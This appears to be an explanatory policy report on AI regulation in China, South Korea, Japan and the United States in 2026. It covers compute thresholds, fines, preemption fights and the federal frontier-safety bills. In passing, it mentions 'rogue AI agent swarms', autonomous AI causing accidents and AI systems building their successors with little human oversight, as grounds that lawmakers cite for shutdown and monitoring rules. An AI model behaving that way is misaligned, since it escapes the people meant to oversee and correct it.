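In *Progressive AI regulation* (2026), published in the state-run China Daily, the law professor Zhang Linghan describes a deliberate series of quick, targeted responses to particular problems, not a cycle. This fits the rules on algorithms, deepfakes and AI companions, which all followed visible complaints. The approach is less reassuring for catastrophic risks, because the first visible problem could be the catastrophe itself.

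### South Korea's binding law with small fines

South Korea's National Assembly merged 19 bills into the AI Basic Act, passed it in December 2024 and gave companies until 22 January 2026 to prepare. Much of the Act is industrial policy that supports data centres, research and small companies. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 added to this support, for instance by favouring AI products in public procurement, according to Sina's *韩国AI监管法规正式实施，AI产业迎来大考* (2026).

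The Act also requires companies to tell people when they are using generative AI and to label what it produces. Suppliers of "high-impact" AI, in fields such as health care, hiring and nuclear power, must manage its risks and keep a person in charge of it. The developer of a model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must identify and reduce risks throughout the model's life, prepare to respond to accidents and report to the science ministry.

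That threshold is ten times the EU's, and a model must meet other criteria too, such as using the most advanced technology. It is also far above what South Korean developers have needed. Researchers commonly estimate training computation as six times the number of parameters (weights) in use at any moment, multiplied by the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training data. For a model with 33 billion parameters in use and 10 trillion tokens, roughly the scale of the largest South Korean models in early 2026, the estimate is:

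6 × (3.3 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations

This is a fiftieth of the threshold. As in Europe, the frontier duty falls mostly on foreign companies, which may have made it easier to pass.

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. A company with sales of $50 billion a year takes in that much about every 13 seconds. The ministry can fine a company for breaking the frontier duty only if it first orders the company to stop or correct the violation and the company ignores the order. The order itself may be the stronger deterrent, since a large company would not want to defy a government in public.

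The ministry has also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, and to investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths. *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business praised this emphasis on guidance. Amazon benefits from the leniency, so its praise is weak evidence that the Act makes anyone safer.

Companies do have some reason to want more time. In November 2026 a lawyer at a large Seoul firm complained that it was still unclear which companies had which duties (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). The lawyer also found the law weak on assigning blame and compensating victims when an autonomous AI system causes an accident. The government's new ethics principles, announced in August, won't settle these questions because, according to experts, they lack both legal force and detail (Lee, 2026, *Korea's AI ethics principles lack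 binding force, specificity*).

Meanwhile, the South Korean government is becoming a large supplier of AI. According to Kim (2026), in *Why South Korea Is Giving 51 Million People Unlimited AI*, it planned to give all 51 million residents free, unlimited use of a chatbot running on South Korean models from December 2026. The science ministry both promotes the AI industry and enforces the Act, much as the US Atomic Energy Commission once both promoted and regulated nuclear power. If the ministry found a serious fault in one of those models, enforcing the Act would embarrass its own government.

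### Why Japan's law has no penalties

Japan has returned to industrial policy on a large scale. In November 2024 its government promised more than 10 trillion yen (about $65 billion) of support for chips and AI by fiscal 2030. The AI Promotion Act, passed in May 2025 as part of the same effort, created an AI headquarters led by the prime minister and required a national plan. Companies must cooperate with government policy, but the Act doesn't penalize those that don't. The government can investigate cases where AI has violated people's rights and then advise the companies.

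Officials left out penalties partly because Japan was behind other rich countries in using and investing in AI, and the government wanted to make it the easiest place in the world to develop the technology. An expert panel also concluded that existing laws already dealt with many of the harms, and that new rules should cover only what those laws and companies' own efforts could not. In October 2024, for example, a Tokyo court convicted a man under existing criminal law for using chatbots to write malware. But he was a user of AI, and the law he broke doesn't require developers to test models before releasing them.

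Japan's older habit of regulating through informal requests may be another reason. Johnson described how the industry ministry, MITI, relied on "administrative guidance", requests that had no legal force but that companies usually followed because the ministry controlled permits and imports. When Sumitomo Metal refused MITI's request to cut steel production in 1965, MITI threatened to restrict its imports of coking coal, and the company gave in. The American government's request to OpenAI in June 2026 worked in much the same way, except that its leverage came from export controls rather than import restrictions.

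Guidance of this kind depends on the ministry controlling something the company needs. Japan's government now has much less to withhold, at least from frontier developers, which are mostly American and don't depend on its subsidies. In January 2026 it pressed X over sexualised images of real people that the Grok chatbot was producing. X restricted the feature, but other governments were threatening it with legal penalties, so Japan's request may not have made much difference.

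### What the comparison can test

| | China | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding duties on AI companies | Many, mostly about content | Labelling, high-impact uses, risks of very large models | A general duty to cooperate |
| Approval before release | Yes, for public services that could sway opinion | No | No |
| Frontier risk | Guidance and voluntary promises | Binding duty above 10²⁶ operations | Guidance and voluntary testing |
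| Largest fine | 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for content violations | 30 million won (about $20,000) | None under the AI law |
| Enforcement by late 2026 | Active on content | No fines for at least the first year | Advice and requests |

Japan shows that strong industrial policy doesn't always bring strong rules. But these cases can't establish how industrial policy changes regulation, because all three countries have a lot of it and nobody can observe how they would have regulated AI without it. Three countries are also too few to separate the effects of industrial policy from those of other differences between them. For example, China would probably censor chatbots whatever its economic policy, since it had issued more than 30 regulations on online content by early 2024.

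South Korea and Japan make a more informative comparison. Both are democracies and American allies with a history of state-led growth, and both subsidise AI heavily, yet only South Korea made its duties binding, so industrial policy can't easily explain the difference. One possible cause is South Korea's 2024 scandal over sexual deepfakes of schoolgirls, a few months before the vote on its AI law, though that would explain the labelling rules better than the duty on very large models.

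The next evidence will also come from South Korea, where the promised year without fines ends in January 2027. The ministry could extend that period. The United States has pressed South Korea not to burden American technology companies and would probably welcome an extension.

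## Who in the United States now wants binding rules, and who opposes them?

American politicians' trust in markets no longer reliably predicts whether they want binding AI rules. Populist Republicans, many Democrats and some leading AI companies are asking for a federal safety law. President Trump, his adviser David Sacks and House Republican leaders have resisted one, although his administration owns about a tenth of Intel and decides which AI chips Nvidia may sell to China. Congress had passed no frontier safety law by 4 December 2026, so the only binding rules for frontier developers came from a few states.

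### How the sides changed

In the 1990s, a Republican could oppose a technology rule by saying that the government should leave companies alone. That argument is harder to make when the party's president has the government buy shares in companies and tells them where they may sell. Opponents of AI rules now rely more on two other arguments: that rules would help China win the AI race, and that fifty states would write fifty different laws. Someone who believes both could still accept a uniform federal law that doesn't slow developers much.

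Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri is the best-known Republican supporter of binding rules. He has long distrusted big technology companies, and in 2023 he and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed licences for advanced AI models. Their current bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and bar developers from releasing advanced systems unless they take part. The department would also propose options for managing superintelligence, including nationalisation, which few Republicans would have put in a bill twenty years ago. Hawley still called the bill "pretty modest" in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*, and said the country needed to track the national security risks.

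On the economic left, Senator Bernie Sanders worries most about who owns AI and who will lose work because of it. His bill would give the public half of each large AI company. He and Representative Greg Casar have also introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would also pause advanced AI development. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, call this position radical but say it is gaining support.

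Politicians who care most about national security are divided over binding rules. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, wants developers to show new models to the government before release. But in 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called getting rid of state AI laws a matter of national security, according to StateScoop. Those who mainly fear that hackers or terrorists will misuse an American model have a reason to support testing, while those who mainly fear a Chinese lead have a reason to oppose any rule that delays developers.

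Sacks, Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson want the government to help American AI companies grow and to keep regulators from hindering them. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Johnson told Congress in September to "not smother American innovation" and that Trump called fears of AI taking over the world a hoax. When reporters asked Trump two weeks later why technology leaders should regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people", according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

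The Cato Institute and the R Street Institute still make the older free-market argument against both safety rules and Trump's shareholdings. But they don't oppose every federal law. Londono (2026), writing for Cato in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, argues that a federal framework could help consumers and industry if it overrode state laws, because a patchwork of rules is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". R Street's Adam Thierer sets the same condition. A federal law probably appeals to both mainly because it could mean fewer rules overall.

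### The 99 to 1 vote

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill by a single vote that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a populist Republican congresswoman from Georgia, voted for the bill and later said she hadn't known about the ban and would have voted no. Senator Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, rewrote the ban to deny federal broadband money to states that regulated AI.

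Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, agreed with Cruz on a five-year version and then abandoned the deal. Tennessee is home to the country music industry and had already outlawed AI copies of singers' voices. Blackburn said the wording could let Big Tech "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed national ones.

On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. Cruz had accepted defeat and voted against his own plan (Brodkin 2025, *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down*).

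The total exaggerates how much senators disliked preemption. Cruz still wanted it, and other Republicans who agreed with him had little reason to anger child-safety groups and their own party's governors by voting for a losing cause. The vote is better evidence that preemption could not pass unless Congress offered something in return. Republican leaders tried to attach it to the defence bill later that year and failed. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money, but an executive order can't repeal a state law, so the laws remained in force.

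### What California and New York require

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, follow it, and publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts lives in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

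New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill only after legislators agreed to replace much of it with wording closer to California's.

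These safety rules are binding, but each company decides how much risk is acceptable, and the state mainly punishes it for breaking or misdescribing its own plan. A developer with a lax plan can therefore comply fully, and neither state can stop a model. Even so, the approach is spreading, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes signs of an emerging consensus, in the United States and abroad, on requiring developers to publish safety frameworks.

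The California law goes further than the federal review of new models in one respect, because it requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally and to send the state regular summaries. The state therefore learns something about models a company has not released, but only through the company's own conclusions.

### Congress trades duties for preemption

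The first serious federal draft appeared on 4 June 2026, two days after Trump signed his order on voluntary reviews. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, called their 269-page text the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks that covered theft of weights, safety incidents and internal use. The maximum penalty was $1 million a day.

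In return, the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois and let state attorneys general enforce the federal standards instead. States could still have regulated how people use AI.

Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) found opposition to the bill from industry, civil society and labour. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, complained that the draft set a federal ceiling on state laws instead of a floor. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft for addressing loss of control over AI but also rejected its preemption of state laws.

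Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but "net-negative as written" because it would preempt state law so broadly. That seems fair, since California already required much of what was in the draft. States would mainly have gained outside audits and heavier fines in exchange for giving up their power to go further.

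Seven weeks later Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Its requirements included independent audits and incident reports, and were stricter for larger developers (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). According to the blog post *Congress moves at tech pace*, the new bill narrowed the preemption and added emergency powers.

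The bill defined a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. In the bill's text, Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the definition covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so a disaster inside the company would count. The sponsors took this central definition almost word for word from California's law, one of the laws that preemption was meant to displace.

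Many Democrats still considered the bill a nonstarter because of preemption, according to Hashim and Irwin, and party leaders resented Trahan for bypassing them. The bill didn't reach a vote. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by mid-September the House had voted on none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer.

### What Cruz blocked on 29 September

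In separate Senate talks, Majority Leader John Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were working on a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The government could block the release of some models, and companies could challenge those decisions in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) adds that the draft would also override state laws and that the senators disagreed about who should run the safety tests. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Cruz expected no committee action before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

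That day Warner asked the Senate to pass a shorter bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release and report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident was an imminent threat to national security. Brian Schatz, a Democratic co-sponsor, asked whether companies heading for "the biggest IPOs in human history" would voluntarily put safety before their share price.

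Cruz objected that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and he described AI as an economic and ideological race with China. The next day he blocked Blackburn's bill to let people sue over AI deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

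One objection was enough to defeat Warner, so the defeat doesn't show how a majority would have voted. It also doesn't show that Cruz opposed all binding rules, since he was negotiating a bill that would let the government block models. By autumn, Cruz and the Democrats disagreed mostly about who would test the models, who could overrule the testers and whether state laws would remain in force. Trump and Johnson were further from agreement because they saw little need for a law.

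Outside Congress, groups that rarely work together had also moved closer together. In a letter to Senate leaders published by ARI (2026), left-leaning organisations such as Public Citizen joined the conservative Institute for Family Studies in demanding compulsory independent audits and mandatory standards set by the government, not the companies. They also asked Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

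### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

Some AI companies say they want binding rules too, which their critics find suspicious. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that developers must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He acknowledged that people had accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" when it supported regulation in the past.

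Amodei (2026) set out principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models and submit to outside testing. Evaluators would work inside the companies with the same access as employees, and the government could block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the wait as a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with little human involvement.

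Anthropic has adopted a milder version for itself. According to *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop the next one, and it has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. If a company produces a new generation every six months, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by at most 8 percent, while a wait of 60 to 90 days could lengthen it by 33 to 50 percent. A company would be reluctant to accept the longer wait unless its rivals had to do the same.

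Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg*. He had accused Anthropic of the same thing in October 2025. The charge usually rests on compliance costs. A safety programme that costs $50 million a year takes 0.1 percent of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion, but 10 percent for one that earns $500 million.

The numbers only partly support the charge, because California's law and the June draft both put their main duties on companies above $500 million. Start-ups would be exempt, and the burden would be heaviest on medium-sized developers. A speed limit would also be an odd way to protect a leading company, because the developer with the strongest model would probably have to wait while others caught up.

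The better evidence of self-interest is a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers and that Politico published on 16 October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it would arguably have made preventing the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. Sacks accuses Anthropic of wanting too much regulation, while safety advocates accused it of wanting too little. The November principles are considerably stronger than the October draft as Hashim describes it, but they are only principles, and the bill the company lobbies for in 2027 will be better evidence of its position.

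In July, more than 1,300 people at leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, also asked the government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act responds directly to that request, according to the office of Rep. Whitesides, one of its sponsors. The bill would have CAISI track how far AI systems can develop their successors, though tracking alone would not slow that development.

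### Polls, money and the midterms

Most Americans wanted AI rules before the incidents of 2026. In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80 percent of adults favoured rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. In a more recent AI Policy Institute poll, 86 percent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed way to shut AI systems down, according to the office of Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. Lieu was promoting his own "kill switch" bill with the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, and an off switch is easy to support in a poll that doesn't mention its drawbacks. Still, majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents agreed, so Republican politicians who oppose such a rule can't count on their voters to share their view.

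The industry tried to influence the elections with money. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (campaign groups that can accept unlimited donations), raised about $125 million in 2025. Its main donors included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The network wanted a single national framework instead of state laws, and its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. On the other side, Carson and a former Republican congressman founded Public First, which aimed to raise $50 million for candidates who favoured safeguards. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026.

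Brockman's position shows how hard it is to classify the companies as supporters or opponents of binding rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in December he and Sam Altman called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". A company can want federal standards and also pay to defeat the people who write state ones, perhaps because it expects the federal standards to be lighter or wants a single set of rules.

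Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November and take control in January 2027. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, a November article in the newsletter Transformer, found that the industry's campaign groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well, but that AI didn't seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The election therefore changed who will write AI bills, but it is weak evidence that voters demanded them. Maria Cantwell, the Democrat in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has called for "constant oversight" of frontier models by the government and independent experts.

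### The three bills of December

In early December, members of Congress presented two new frontier AI bills and Trahan's revision of a third. None is law, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in the new Congress. Hashim and colleagues compare the three and consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Trahan (D) | Schiff (D) | Beyer and Jacobs (D), Maloy (R) |
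| Regulator | New, in the Commerce Department | New, in the Commerce Department | New, in the Commerce Department |
| Testing | By independent verification organisations | By independent verification organisations | By government evaluators inside the companies |
| Power to block a model | Yes | Yes; every advanced model needs approval before release | Yes; the Commerce Secretary decides |
| Liability | In a separate Trahan bill | No special regime reported | Developers answer for unintended actions their models take against third parties |
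| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |
| Start date | Unclear | Unclear | Emergency orders almost at once; most duties after 18 months |

The revised FRONTIER Act lets the government block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards. This approach may appeal to Republicans who dislike detailed rules, but it could leave developers unsure what makes a model too dangerous, as the White House's unpublished framework does now.

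Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, in effect writing the administration's de facto licensing into law. Schiff's reasons come partly from social media. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), he said Congress had failed there by letting private companies regulate themselves, and he called for independent monitors inside AI companies. But his bill and Trahan's both leave the testing to private organisations, so much would depend on who pays them and who checks their work.

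Under the SAFE AI Act, the government would set safety standards and test models both before a company used them internally and before it released them. CAISI could limit how fast a developer's models gained abilities, or how much the developer put into developing them, and could require meaningful human oversight of the work. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

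These are much larger jobs than CAISI does today. Placing ten evaluators in each of five companies would take 50 people, but CAISI's yearly budget would pay for only about 40. The 18-month delay would give it time to hire, but if Congress passed the bill in June 2027, most duties would not begin until December 2028. In those 18 months, a company that produced a new generation of models every six months would have built three more.

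### What moved the politicians

The incidents of 2026 probably explain most of why the proposals became stronger. In 2025 the strictest frontier law any American government had enacted mainly required developers to publish and follow a safety plan, and Congress was debating whether to forbid even that. By September 2026 Thune, the Republican majority leader, was helping to draft a government power to block models. Bullock dates the shift in the debate to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos. Hawley and Blumenthal cited "rogue AI agent swarms" when they asked for a vote on their bill, and Lieu's office cited both the Hugging Face breach and the forced withdrawal of Fable. Politicians often use a recent crisis to promote a bill they already wanted, and Hawley and Blumenthal had wanted one since 2023. But Cruz and Thune had shown no earlier interest in blocking models, so their change of position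 is harder to explain without the incidents.

The wider turn away from free markets matters more for explaining why some Republicans were willing to regulate before Mythos, as shown by Hawley's licensing proposal, Blackburn's revolt and the 99 to 1 vote. The populists who backed tariffs and industrial policy were already used to telling large companies what to do, and they gave Democrats Republican partners who would have been hard to find in the 1990s. But the same turn also produced Sacks's programme to build up AI as a national industry, which the president has supported. The two effects may roughly cancel out in Congress.

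Party competition best explains the change on preemption. The June draft, the original FRONTIER Act and the Senate negotiators' draft all had Republican backing, and all overrode state laws to some degree. None of the December bills overrides stronger state laws. By then Democrats had won the election and no longer needed to offer as much, while state laws had not noticeably improved. Several Democrats had rejected preemption in October, when they already expected to win. Obernolte, who led the original FRONTIER Act with Trahan, has not formally joined the revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Republicans can still demand preemption in exchange for their votes.
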